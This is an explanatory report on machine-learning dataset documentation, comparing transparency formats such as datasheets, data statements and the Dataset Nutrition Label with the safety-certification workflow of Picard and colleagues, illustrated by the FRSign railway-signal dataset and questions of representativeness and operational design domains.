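# Dataset documentation standards for machine learning: quality criteria, datasheets and the Dataset Nutrition Label

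## What dataset documentation is and where it came from

Dataset documentation is the written record that accompanies a machine learning dataset. It describes what the dataset contains, where the data came from, who labelled it and how, and which uses suit it. Documentation standards specify what this record must cover, and some also set requirements for the data itself. Engineers who wanted to certify safety-critical systems in aviation, rail and road transport wrote one group of these standards, and researchers worried about bias and accountability in machine learning began writing the other in 2018.

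Datasets need documentation largely because people train models on data that strangers collected, often for some other purpose, and can seldom ask the makers about it. Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) report in *CroissantMiner* that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has more than 500,000 public datasets, with over 32,000 new ones a month during 2025. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires every dataset submitted to its 2026 edition to come with a machine-readable description that includes fields on responsible use.

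### The parts of a dataset

Train drivers today read railway signals by eye. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) uses a system that does this automatically as its running example. Picard and colleagues work for Safran, Thales, the car-parts maker Continental and SNCF, the French national railway. Their software receives one colour image from a camera on the train, plus a box marking where the signal is in that image, and has to name the signal's state, such as steady green, single red or two horizontal yellows.

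To build this, developers collect a dataset, a large number of images for which they already have the right answer. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the model's answers fit, so nobody has to write rules about red and green pixels. A public dataset exists for this task. Harb, Rébéna and colleagues (2020) describe in *FRSign* how they filmed signals from a train that ran twice a month between Villeneuve-Saint-Georges and Montereau, in the Paris region.

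An **instance** is one item in a dataset. FRSign has 105,352 instances, each an image; in other datasets an instance may be a table row or a sentence. A **label** is the answer attached to an instance. Developers train the model to give that answer or test the model's output against it. FRSign's labels record which of six types of signal panel appears and the state the panel shows.

An **annotator** is the person or program that assigns labels. FRSign's annotators worked by hand, marking each video sequence during which a signal kept one state and giving every image in the sequence that label. An image from a blinking sequence, caught while the lamp is lit, can look exactly like an image of a steady lamp, so the label holds information that the instance lacks. Labels can also arise without an annotator. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) gives the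 example of star ratings, which researchers use as labels for the mood of a written review.

**Metadata** is data that describes other data. For each FRSign sequence, it includes the camera, the lens, the date and time, the frame rate and whether the signal stood on the train's own track.

Developers then divide the instances into **splits**. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020), a list of recommendations from the same working group as Picard's paper, defines the splits by their use. Developers use the training set to set the model's parameters. During training, they use the validation set to check how well the model handles data outside the training set and to choose settings of the learning algorithm, such as the learning rate. They use the test set to evaluate the finished model.

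A test score means little unless the test images are new to the model, and this is easy to get wrong with images taken from video. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that FRSign's images come from only 393 video sequences, with about 268 images each on average and more than 5,000 in one sequence. Neighbouring images in a sequence are almost identical, so if a developer splits the images at random, the test set will contain many near-copies of training images. Picard and colleagues warn that this leads to an over-optimistic score. It is safer to put all the images from a sequence in the same split.

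### Why the model depends on the data

Picard and colleagues compare the data in machine learning to the binary code of ordinary software. The code of an ordinary control system defines every possible behaviour, so engineers can verify some properties from the code alone. A trained model's behaviour comes largely from its training examples, so a flaw in those examples acts like a bug that nobody can find by reading the program.

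FRSign shows how a small flaw in recording can lead to wrong labels. Most of the panels that Harb and colleagues filmed use LED lights on a supply that pulses at 100 Hz, so a steady lamp appears to blink on video if the exposure is too short. In French signalling, a steady green light means go, and a blinking green one tells the driver to slow to 160 km/h. Annotators working from badly exposed footage would have labelled steady signals as blinking, and a model trained on those labels would have repeated the mistake. The team noticed the problem and set the exposure to avoid it.

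Gaps in the data are harder to notice than errors. Harb and colleagues list rain, snow and fog among the conditions FRSign still needs to cover, along with the remaining panel types and the rest of the French network. Trains have to obey signals in any weather, and a ten-car passenger train at 100 km/h needs about 500 metres to stop, so the system must also read signals from far away. A recogniser trained on FRSign could still score very well on a test set drawn from FRSign, because that test set has the same gaps.

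A model can also learn to rely on features of a dataset that are irrelevant to its task. Cappi and colleagues give the example of a set of cat and dog photographs in which every cat is indoors beside a food bowl and every dog is outside against a green background. A model could tell the two groups apart by the bowl or the background and ignore the animal. Cappi and colleagues add that whether this is a bias depends on the task. For a system that detects animals eating, the bowls would not be a bias, and the dog photographs would be the ones that did not fit the task.

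When the data describe people, the same mechanism leads to unequal treatment. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) cites a test of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men but were wrong on as many as 33% of darker-skinned women.

### Criterion, check and disclosure

Picard and colleagues require their signal recogniser to work by day and by night. Given this requirement, someone could write three different things about a dataset.

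A **quality criterion** is a requirement for the data, such as that a third of the images must show signals in darkness. A **check** is a procedure for finding out whether the data meet the criterion, such as using the date and time of every image to work out where the sun stood, then counting the images taken in darkness. A **disclosure** is what the dataset's makers tell readers about it, for example that they filmed mostly in daylight.

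Standards bodies define both data quality and verification in terms of requirements. ISO 5259, the international standard on data quality for machine learning, treats quality as a sign that data fulfil an organisation's requirements for a specific context, as quoted in *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026). Under this definition, a dataset can be good only for a particular use. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites the road-vehicle document ISO/PAS 8800, which defines verification as confirming through objective evidence that the data or system fulfils specified requirements. Verifying a dataset therefore depends on having a requirement to check it against, while disclosing information about it does not.

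In practice, a dataset often has one or two of the three without the rest. Harb and colleagues plainly disclose that FRSign lacks bad weather, but the metadata has no weather column, so a railway with a criterion for fog could not check it by program. Somebody would have to look through the images or match the dates against weather records. The recorded times would make it easy to check for darkness, but the dataset's makers set no target for night footage. A poor dataset can still be honestly documented, or pass every check against a badly chosen criterion.

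### Aviation and rail

Transport had written requirements for data long before machine learning did. Aircraft use databases to navigate, and the aviation standard ED-76A/DO-200B governs how suppliers process this data between its origin and its use on board. According to Picard and colleagues, a supplier has to set requirements for the data's accuracy, resolution, traceability, timeliness, completeness and format, and for confidence that it has not been corrupted. Further requirements cover the processing itself and the reviews and audits that confirm the other requirements are met. In rail, the standard EN 50128 calls for the data that configures a signalling system to be complete, correct and mutually compatible, and strongly recommends formal mathematical proof for the two highest safety levels.

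These industries already had criteria and checks, and Picard and colleagues think the general approach carries over to machine learning, though the details are harder to transfer. It is easy to define a complete airport database, which might contain all the runways and taxiways in France, and the precision it needs follows from the precision of the flight path that the software computes. Nobody can list every image that a camera on a train might capture, so a statistical criterion has to replace strict completeness. It is also much harder to derive requirements for the images from what the system must do, because the algorithm is itself learned from the images, and in some cases the examples are the only specification.

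Their answer is a set of three documents. The Dataset Definition Standard (DDS) gives general recommendations, the Dataset Requirement Specification (DRS) states the criteria for one particular dataset, and the Dataset Verification Plan (DVP) sets out the checks. The documents were not mainly meant for the public, and in 2020 an outsider who wanted to read the DDS had to request a copy. The DDS is dated December 2020, became public in January 2021, and is described in its text as a work in progress.

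Aviation still follows this order. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes the objectives that the European regulator EASA is preparing. Under them, an applicant first writes down quality requirements for the training, validation and test data. Later it confirms that the test data cover the system's operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which the system has to work.

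### Research on transparency

The other line of work adapted documentation practices from other fields. Gebru and colleagues circulated the first draft of their datasheet proposal on 23 March 2018. They took the idea from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They argue that biases in a dataset spread through a machine-learning system much as small variations in a capacitor can upset a whole circuit. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) followed in May with a label modelled on the "Nutrition Facts" panel, which a US law of 1990 made compulsory on many foods. Bender and Friedman drew on psychology and medicine, which require researchers to report standard facts about the people they study, a practice that language research lacked. In two surveys Bender and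 Friedman cite, between 33% and 81% of papers did not name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English.

An electronic component's datasheet relies on international standards that specify manufacturing conditions and tests. The nutrition panel on food is required by law and uses a benchmark, the "Daily Value". The 2018 proposals borrowed these formats without equivalent standards, legal duties or benchmarks, and offer disclosure instead. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet does not verify or prove what a dataset contains, although some of their questions invite the makers to describe checks they have carried out. Holland and colleagues go a little further, since software computes part of their label from the data itself, but the label has no pass mark.

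The railway has one use in mind and can write criteria for it, but someone who publishes a dataset for anyone to use cannot foresee every use, as Gebru and colleagues concede. They therefore cannot say in advance what would make the data good enough, so it is sensible for them to stop at disclosure, describing the data and leaving users to judge it. This depends on publishers writing good descriptions, and *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites recent studies that found such documents often inconsistent, incomplete and without a clear purpose.

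Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues at Google (2020) come closest to joining the two traditions in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*. They treat building a dataset as a form of engineering and ask for separate documents at each stage, as in software development. One document states the requirements, and another reports whether the dataset meets them, ideally as a plain pass or fail. Reviewers and auditors can read the whole series, so the scheme combines a criterion, a check and disclosure.

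Later proposals mostly changed the form of the disclosure. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022) presents a redesign planned for release in late 2020. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) covers the card templates of Hugging Face and GEM, a benchmark for text generation. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) proposes structured summaries to complement the longer formats. These formats are all prose for human readers, and Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (2024), in *Croissant*, object that machines struggle to process it. Their format puts the description into a standard file that software can load. A program can check that such a file follows the format, but a valid file can still contain false statements.

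The two lines grew up with little contact. Neither Picard and colleagues nor Cappi and colleagues cite any of the 2018 proposals, although all three had been in circulation for well over a year. In order of date, the main proposals are these:

| Date | Proposal | Source | Offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Datasheets for datasets (first draft) | Gebru and colleagues | Disclosure |
| May 2018 | Dataset Nutrition Label | Holland and colleagues | Disclosure, partly computed |
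| December 2018 | Data statements | Bender and Friedman | Disclosure |
| 2020 | DRS and DVP | Picard and colleagues | Criterion and check |
| October 2020 | Documents for each stage of dataset development | Hutchinson and colleagues | Criterion, check and disclosure |
| Late 2020 | Dataset Nutrition Label, second generation | Chmielinski and colleagues | Disclosure |
| January 2021 | DDS | Cappi and colleagues | Criterion |
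| August 2021 | Hugging Face and GEM card templates | *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* | Disclosure |
| April 2022 | Data Cards | Pushkarna and colleagues | Disclosure |
| March 2024 | Croissant | Akhtar and colleagues | Machine-readable disclosure |

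## How Picard et al. specify and check a dataset

Before a safety-critical system goes into service, its makers must convince an authority that it meets fixed safety objectives, usually by following industry standards that the authority accepts. Picard and colleagues used a railway signal recogniser as their test case and found no agreed standard or regulation for the images it learns from. Because signals keep trains a safe distance apart, railways place signalling at SIL 4, the highest level on their safety scale and roughly equivalent to aviation's DAL A.

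### What the aviation and rail standards do not cover

ED-76A/DO-200B requires suppliers of aeronautical data to document each processing step, control versions, manage staff skills, qualify their software tools and guard against tampering. Picard and colleagues point out that compliance concerns how the data are handled and gives no information about the data themselves.

The 2011 edition of EN 50128, the railway software standard, mentions AI only as a possible way to predict and correct faults, and only for systems at SIL 0, the lowest safety integrity level. Its rules on configuration data suit data with a strict structure, which a collection of photographs lacks. Engineers can describe a track layout, for example, as a network of areas and prove mathematically that a route leads from every area to every other. SOTIF, a 2019 document on road vehicles, covers functions that misjudge a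 situation, including those that use machine learning, but its guidance on collecting data contains little more than advice to reduce hazards such as unintended bias.

Both DO-200B and EN 50128 also assume that code and data have separate roles, which is not true when a model learns its behaviour from images. The problem is worst when the images are also the only specification. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels count as a yellow lamp in fog, so the developers define the task with examples that pair an image with the right answer. A wrong example is then a mistake in the specification, and a test set with the same mistake would not reveal it.

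### Three documents and three experts

The workflow starts with the DDS, which sets out good practices for any machine-learning project. Picard and colleagues extended DO-200B's quality requirements to cover representativeness, bias, outliers and redundancy, and extended its processing rules to cover collection, labelling and splits. They write that machine-learning researchers and standards bodies would ideally do this work together.

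The DRS combines requirements from the system's specification, such as working by day and by night, with requirements from the DDS that no railway specification would mention, such as not splitting near-identical video frames between the training and test sets. It states both kinds as criteria for one dataset, with figures where possible.

The DVP gives a procedure for checking every requirement in the DRS. If a program can do the check, the plan contains code or pseudo-code and states how the program goes through the data and what error it tolerates. If people have to do it, the plan states which images they sample, what skills and tools they need and how they decide. Picard and colleagues prefer programs because they check every image, usually cost less and can run again each time the dataset grows.

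The team has to write the DVP before it collects any images, because a check may need information that the recogniser never uses. For instance, to check where the sun was, the team needs to know the time and the train's position. The people filming must record both, because they may not be able to recover them afterwards.

Three experts do the work together:

- **The application expert** knows how the railway runs and what happens when a system misreads a signal. This person answers for the dataset's representativeness and plays a leading part in writing the DRS.
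- **The acquisition expert** knows the camera, whatever might disturb its images, and the side effects of steps such as compression, and contributes heavily to both the DRS and the DVP.
- **The machine-learning expert** brings the DDS, adapts it to the project and watches for leaks between splits, for bias and for incoherent labelling.

Picard and colleagues call it bad practice to build a dataset from off-the-shelf data or recording equipment, although this is common. Most public datasets would therefore be a poor starting point for their method.

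The workflow came out of a working group on AI certification that began in April 2019, with members from aviation, road transport, rail and energy. Pagetti (2022), in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, presents the same documents and experts but spells out DVP as "Dataset Validation Protocol". The original name fits better because validation in the DDS means confirming that something suits its intended use, whereas the DVP compares a dataset with its written requirements.

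### Validity, innocuity and completeness

Picard and colleagues require the contents of a DRS to be valid, complete and innocuous.

**Validity** means that every image-label pair agrees with what the system is supposed to do. Somebody has to confirm this before training, which can be hard. In the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, some apparent mistakes by the best classifier trained on FRSign turned out to be wrong labels. In other cases the label was right, but glare or a recording fault hid the light's true state. For example, a violet lamp might look red on camera. In French signalling, violet means a maintenance stop and red an ordinary stop, so the DRS has to settle whether the label follows the lamp or the picture.

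**Innocuity** means that the dataset specifies nothing beyond the intended function, or that any extra has been shown not to harm safety. FRSign may fail this requirement. The thesis's best classifier identified 92% of the test images correctly, and it relied on the lamps to recognise red, yellow and violet signals. For white signals, the strongest cue seemed to be a distortion at the image edges, which has nothing to do with signalling. The 92% score did not reveal this problem. The thesis suggests that biases in the dataset may be to blame and calls for a broader collection of images. Methods for tracing a network's cues are approximate, so the finding is a strong hint but not proof.

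**Completeness** means that the dataset represents all the conditions the system can be expected to encounter. Picard and colleagues show that even an explicit requirement to work by day and by night needs interpreting, since it could refer to a range of light levels or of sun elevations. Light level does not match the sun's elevation in a tunnel at noon or a floodlit station at midnight.

The DRS leaves out most conditions, probably including the phase of the moon, and somebody has to decide whether these omissions matter. That depends on the algorithm, which may not exist yet when the team writes the DRS, so Picard and colleagues suggest refining the DRS alongside the model.

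### From the lamp to the camera

Drivers' experience is a natural source of relevant conditions. Drivers know that speed and changes of contrast make signals harder to read, and Picard and colleagues would include both, even though they may matter much less to software. They worry more about conditions such as temperature, which make no difference to a driver but might matter to a model, because nobody would think to list them.

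The recogniser's only input is an image, so anything that affects its answer must first affect the image. Picard et al. therefore follow the light from the lamp to the sensor and ask at each point what could change the image. They then do the same for the mechanical links from the camera to the train, the track, the ground and the signal. On a banked curve, the train leans and the signal appears tilted, so the bank angle belongs in the DRS.

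The table below applies this to the railway case. It combines the examples from Picard et al. with conditions from Cappi et al. and Harb et al.

| Point on the path | What it can do to the image | What to specify or record |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp and power supply | Pulsing LEDs look like a blinking signal | Exposure time |
| Signal panel | Graffiti or damage changes its look | Condition and type of panel |
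| Air | Fog, rain, snow and heat haze blur or hide the lamp | Level of each |
| Sun | Shadows and flare | Elevation, and direction relative to the camera |
| Track | Banking tilts the signal | Bank angle |
| Train | Movement and vibration disturb the view | Speed, camera mounting |
| Windscreen | Dirt covers the signal | Presence of dirt |
| Camera and image file | Resolution and compression alter detail | Camera, settings, file format |

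The DDS appendix, a partial list of railway conditions, shows how easily such a list can be written from the driver's point of view. It covers weather, light, the signal, surroundings and obstacles, but omits the train's speed, its vibration and the camera. Its entry on changing light mentions the pupil reflex, which affects a driver's eye but not a camera.

Picard and colleagues did not test whether features that people ignore affect a model, but later evidence suggests that they can. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other software to use. They photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then had each encoder match a given photo to its partner. The encoders did worse when all the wrong candidates came from the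 same type of camera as the given photo, and even one that otherwise scored almost perfectly could fall below 85%. Compression and sharpening too slight for most people to notice also left traces in the encoders' output.

Such traces did the most damage when they correlated with the subject of the image. When Ramos and colleagues mixed compression levels at random, accuracy usually dropped only slightly. A railway dataset would risk this problem if most of the white signals were filmed with one camera and most of the red ones with another. FRSign's makers used two cameras with different resolutions and recorded which one filmed each sequence, so anyone can check for this.

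### The sun-elevation check

Picard and colleagues describe one automatic check in full. The sun's elevation affects shadows, flare and the whole look of a landscape, so the DRS contains a histogram with the share of images wanted in each elevation range. A program computes the sun's elevation for each image from its time and GPS position, using Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. It then compares the distribution of the images with the histogram in the DRS. The error in each range must not exceed 10%.

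That last rule can be read in two ways, and an invented example shows the difference. The DRS asks for 20% of images with the sun below the horizon, 30% with it low, 30% with it at middle height and 20% with it high. The dataset has 12%, 33%, 33% and 22% respectively.

| Sun | Specified | Found | Difference in percentage points | Error relative to specified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the horizon | 20% | 12% | −8 | 40% |
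| Low | 30% | 33% | +3 | 10% |
| Middle | 30% | 33% | +3 | 10% |
| High | 20% | 22% | +2 | 10% |

If 10% means percentage points, the dataset passes, because the largest gap is 8 points. If it means 10% of the specified share, the dataset fails, because it has 40% fewer night images than the DRS requires (1,200 instead of 2,000 in a dataset of 10,000 images). The pseudo-code does not show which meaning is intended, because it sets the tolerance to 0.1 and passes it to a comparison function that Picard and colleagues name but do not write out.

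Neither reading works well for rare categories. If the tolerance is in percentage points, a category that should hold 10% of the images or less could be empty and still pass. If it is a relative error, a category specified at 1% of 10,000 images would need 90 to 110 images, and a random draw from the specified mixture would miss that range about three times in ten. A DRS therefore needs to give the formula, and probably a separate tolerance for rare categories.

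The check also shows why the DVP has to come first. FRSign's metadata has no GPS position. This does little harm because the images come from one line near Paris, so assuming a single position for all of them would put the sun's elevation wrong by about half a degree at most. In a dataset covering the whole country, the sun's elevation could differ by more than eight degrees between Dunkirk and the Pyrenees.

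A dataset can also match every histogram and still lack an important combination of conditions. Suppose the DRS asks for 20% night images and 20% rain, and all the rain in the dataset falls by day. Both checks pass, yet the dataset has no image of rain at night, although 4% of images should show it if rain is equally likely at any hour. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, addresses this by modelling the operating conditions and the links between them, such as summer being warmer than winter. The modeller gives the frequency of each condition and a rule for how one affects another, and an algorithm calculates the probability of each combination. Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on automatic trains and proposes using it to assess training data as well as to draw test cases. The method requires more work from the application expert, who has to supply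 the rules as well as the frequencies.

### The published DDS

Picard and colleagues described a first version of the DDS with around 50 recommendations. The version Cappi and colleagues published has 44. REC 1 to 25 deal with collecting data, REC 26 to 38 with labelling, and REC 39 to 44 with the training, validation and test sets. The authors define one property at a time, explain its objectives and then give their recommendations. Much of the text concerns representativeness, traceability and labels, but it also covers four other properties.

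**Accuracy and precision** have unusual meanings here: data are accurate if they closely resemble what the system will receive in operation, and precise if records of the same situation are close to one another. Under REC 10 and 11, developers should identify every difference between the recording and operational equipment, and every processing step that degrades the data, and estimate the effects. A team can degrade sharp images to match a poorer operational camera, but not the reverse. Cappi and colleagues also advise using lossless compression as far as possible, advice that the results of Ramos and colleagues have strengthened since 2020.

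**Reliability** means that data are credible and relevant to the conditions of use. Developers should remove outliers (REC 12) and assess their sources (REC 13). An outlier here is an item irrelevant to operation, however common. A rare photograph of a snow-covered signal should therefore stay in, although a program that removes statistically unusual images might delete it.

**Data consistency** means that records of the same thing do not contradict each other, as two birthdays for one person would. Under REC 14 to 17, developers write down the constraints their data must satisfy, check the data against them and use one format throughout. Cappi and colleagues concede that such constraints can be hard to state for images. They are easier to state for metadata. Harb and colleagues list the states each type of panel can show, so a program could reject any record in which a panel with three vertical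 lamps shows two horizontal yellow lights.

**Unintended bias** is the over- or under-representation of some feature with respect to the task. In the cats-and-dogs example, the cats differ from the dogs in background, and they are also all idle and mostly facing the camera. REC 24 recommends a rigorous specification before collection and REC 25 a check afterwards, which amounts to writing a good DRS and carrying out the DVP. These steps catch only the features that somebody thought to list. Somebody writing a specification for pet photographs would probably include the background but might well forget which way the animal is looking. REC 42 recommends automatic detection of bias in the training data but names no method.

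The text is visibly a draft. Some cross-references for traceability rules point to REC 6, although those rules start at REC 8, and the last recommendation has two numbers. The recommendations also alternate between "must", "shall" and "should". In technical standards, "shall" normally marks a requirement and "should" marks advice, so an auditor could not be sure which of the 44 recommendations are binding.

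### How far the method has been tried

Picard and colleagues write that all the recommendations in the DDS improve the quality of a dataset, but they report no experiment that shows this. They illustrate the method on one use case and write out one check. They give no results from a real dataset and don't compare models trained with and without the method. This shows readers how to test a dataset against its DRS, but not whether a recogniser trained on a dataset that passes makes fewer mistakes.

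The wording often leaves the threshold open. Under REC 5, the different operational situations should be "sufficiently represented", and Cappi and colleagues admit that it is difficult to say how much data this takes. It is reasonable to leave the figure to the DRS, since a general document can hardly give one number for every system. But REC 5 doesn't settle what counts as a situation either. Excluding stray lights and objects in the way, the appendix lists 15 railway conditions with two to five levels each, which makes about 4.7 million combinations. Some are impossible, such as heavy snow with strong heat haze, but the total is about 45 times the number of images in FRSign. A dataset of FRSign's size could cover every situation if each level of each condition counts as one, but no railway could collect enough data if each combination does.

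In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) later applied similar ideas to landing aircraft. They started from the range of positions and angles of an aircraft on approach and worked out where the runway can appear in the image. Their first image generator could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, so they narrowed the system's operating conditions to clear daylight, a restriction that a second generator later made unnecessary. To check representativeness, they assumed that the test set reflected the operating conditions and compared the training set with it. The comparison exposed a shortage of images in which the runway looks large, as it does just before landing, but it could not show whether either set matches real landings. This study does not measure the effect on a trained model either.

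The working group came to doubt that a careful process is enough. By March 2022, Pagetti called process-based development insufficient because uncertainty remains in both the dataset and the training, and proposed combining a careful process with computed statistical guarantees.

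## Representativeness and the size of the test set

The statistical guarantees that the working group wanted to add to a careful process all depend on a test set. Developers count a model's errors on the test set to estimate how often the model will fail in service. For this estimate to be reliable, the test set has to resemble the data the system will encounter and contain enough independent instances. The DDS makes recommendations on both points, though Cappi and colleagues acknowledge in its conclusion that representativeness needs more investigation.

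### Two versions of one requirement

Picard and colleagues quote a few clauses from an early version of the DDS. These define a sample as representative if its key features have the same distribution as in the population, and the definition applies to both training and test data. The classes that a system must tell apart also have to appear in the same proportions as in operation, and developers must justify any difference. A footnote gives two acceptable reasons: steering the system towards safety and analysing its performance in finer detail.

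The published DDS has almost the same definition but applies it more narrowly. Cappi and colleagues require data to match the proportions found in operation when developers test the system's performance, but not strictly for training. Developers may fill the training set with difficult, critical or especially informative situations, such as an aircraft's take-off and landing, but it must still cover as much as possible of what the system will encounter.

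Suppose, for illustration, that one signal in a thousand shows a violet light. A training set of 10,000 images in operational proportions would have ten violet signals, too few to learn much from. The early version would require a written justification before the team added more, while the published version would let it add 500 without one. A test set of the same size should still have only ten, because 500 would give the rare state fifty times its real weight in the score.

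### What "representative" can mean

Statisticians have argued about the word "representative" for more than a century. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, go back to 1895, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Nicolai Kiær proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a sample could replace a full count. Some members thought the idea dangerous. In 1979, the American statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller began to catalogue how people used the term. They found that it could mean a miniature of the population, a typical case, a sample that includes every group, or unsupported praise for the data.

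Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, reduce the list to three measurable concepts. Reflection means that the sample has the same proportions as the population. Coverage means that every relevant part of the population appears, in whatever proportion. Representatives are single typical instances that stand for whole groups. In these terms, the published DDS requires reflection in the performance test and coverage in training.

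In dataset papers, "representative" usually means coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 108 papers introducing datasets at NeurIPS in 2021 and 32 from ICCV, a computer-vision conference, in the same year. The coverage sense appeared in 61% of the NeurIPS papers and 84% of the ICCV papers, and the miniature sense in 14% and 31%. Twelve papers claimed representativeness without support. The datasheet for one stated that passages sampled from Wikipedia represented all possible information that depends on time. A railway that read "representative" in a dataset's description therefore could not assume that the dataset's proportions match those of any population.

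The two senses of representativeness also lead to different models. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard used census survey data on 195,665 people in California to predict income from age, schooling, hours worked and six other features. They trained one set of models on samples with the true mix of age, sex and race, and another on samples that favoured people with few close neighbours in the data, which raises the share of unusual cases. When tested on other Californians, the second set had a squared error about 5% higher, but its predictions for Native Americans, who make up 0.9% of the data, were closer to its predictions for White people. The second set also did better in 41 of the 50 places tested outside California (the other 49 states and Puerto Rico), with an average gain of 4%.

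These were linear regressions on a table, so the figures are weak evidence of how much a network that reads railway signals would gain or lose. But the direction of the effects fits the DDS. A team that films in one region and will run its trains in another has good reason to train for coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard warn that this kind of sampling helps a small group only if its members look different from the majority in the data.

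An uneven sample can still produce accurate overall estimates. Chasalow and Levy recount that the statistician Jerzy Neyman argued in 1934 for applying the term "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample. People may have unequal chances of selection as long as the statistician knows those chances and weights the results accordingly. For example, if fog occurs 1% of the time, a railway could make 20% of its test images foggy, then count each fog error as a twentieth of an error and every other error as about 1.24 errors. The overall score would be right on average, and the railway would learn far more about performance in fog. REC 6 of the DDS doesn't allow this because it requires the proportions in the test set to match those in operation, although Cappi and colleagues do allow extra tests for difficult situations.

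### REC 1 to 7

REC 1 and 2 deal with equipment. Developers must record the data with a chain of devices as close as possible to the one in service, checking the quality of the data, the recording conditions and the hardware. They should validate the complete system on data from the actual chain. For a railway, that means running the final tests with the camera that the trains will carry. FRSign's makers filmed it with two cameras of their own choosing, so it could serve for development at most.

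Under REC 3, developers define the ODD and name the variables that describe it, such as time of day, brightness and weather. REC 4 requires them to trace the training and test sets to the ODD. In practice somebody has to attach these variables to every instance, because otherwise nobody can tell which part of the ODD an image belongs to. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) describes how to do this with a specification that turns the ODD into a list of attributes, which the team then samples one by one.

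REC 5 does not specify how much data each situation needs, but REC 6 requires developers to evaluate performance on data in which brightness, temperature, vibration and other conditions occur in the proportions expected in operation.

REC 6 assumes that the developers know how often each condition occurs. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), from the same research programme, says that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. Weather records can supply the frequency of fog along a line. The DDS appendix lists plastic bags among the things that can hide a signal, but no archive records how often that happens. The expected proportion of conditions like these has to be estimated.

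Under REC 7, once the system is in service, developers must maintain the data they need to judge whether operating conditions comply with the ODD. If the ODD excludes heavy fog, for example, the train needs a way to detect it.

Cappi and colleagues also define data currency, the preservation of representativeness over time. They make the system's user responsible for it, since the dataset's makers cannot control what happens later. Their only example is that the user must keep the same sensors, but representativeness can also be lost when a railway replaces its lamps or trees grow up beside the track.

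Updating data about people does not resolve every objection to its use. Chasalow and Levy describe American life insurers in the 1880s who charged Black customers the standard premium for two-thirds of the standard benefit, citing mortality figures from the 1870 census and other records. Campaigners objected that figures from the years just after slavery could not represent the future, an objection that a new sample would have answered. They also argued that equal treatment was a right whatever the figures showed, which a new sample would not have addressed.

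### Why no dataset covers everything

The 15 railway conditions counted earlier from the DDS appendix make about 4.7 million combinations, and even a subset of the conditions makes too many to film. The five weather variables (fog, heat haze, rain, snow and cloud) have three levels each, which makes 243 combinations. Excluding stray sources such as car lights, the appendix has four light variables: the sun's height (three levels), its direction relative to the train (three), the ambient light (two) and how quickly the light changes (three). These make 54 combinations, so weather and light together make 243 × 54 = 13,122.

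Adding three distances to the signal and five kinds of location, such as a station or a tunnel, brings the total to 196,830 combinations. That is nearly twice the number of images in FRSign, and it does not count the condition of the signal or anything that blocks the view. Even if nine in ten combinations could never occur, almost 20,000 would remain, most of them so rare that a crew could wait years to film one.

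A common alternative is to cover pairs of conditions instead of full combinations. The same eleven variables have only 523 pairs of levels, such as strong fog with a sun behind the train, and a single image covers 55 of them. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, EASA's planned objectives for aviation include this kind of coverage. A dataset can include every pair and still have no image that combines fog, a low sun and a distant signal, so pairwise coverage works best if failures rarely require a combination of three conditions.

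Even a dataset with every combination of the listed conditions would cover only those conditions. Kiær hoped for a sample that would match the population on every variable at once. Chasalow and Levy call this impossible because nobody can check every variable, the match would also have to hold for all combinations of variables, and a perfect miniature would have to contain a miniature of itself. They cite a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a group tries to assemble a congress that represents all of humanity and finds that it would have to include the whole world.

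The same difficulty appears with a handful of variables. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard mention that Yang and colleagues tried in 2020 to balance the people shown in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Yang and colleagues could balance only one attribute at a time, such as gender or race, because the combined categories had too few pictures.

Checking recorded data for cases that fit nowhere on the list can reveal gaps in the list itself. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures by de Gelder and colleagues for automated driving: the share of the ODD that the recorded scenarios cover, and the share of the recorded driving that fits into the catalogue of scenario categories. If a tenth of the driving belongs to no category, the catalogue is incomplete.

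### Building a dataset from the ODD

Engineers cannot cover every condition, so they first limit the conditions in which the system may work. These conditions are its operational design domain (ODD), a term from SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation. SAE J3016 applies the term to a driving system or one of its features, whereas EASA applies it to the machine-learning component alone. ISO 34503, a later road-vehicle standard, distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the conditions the vehicle may actually encounter. Developers try to bring the ODD close to the target domain and must make sure that the system is off outside the ODD.

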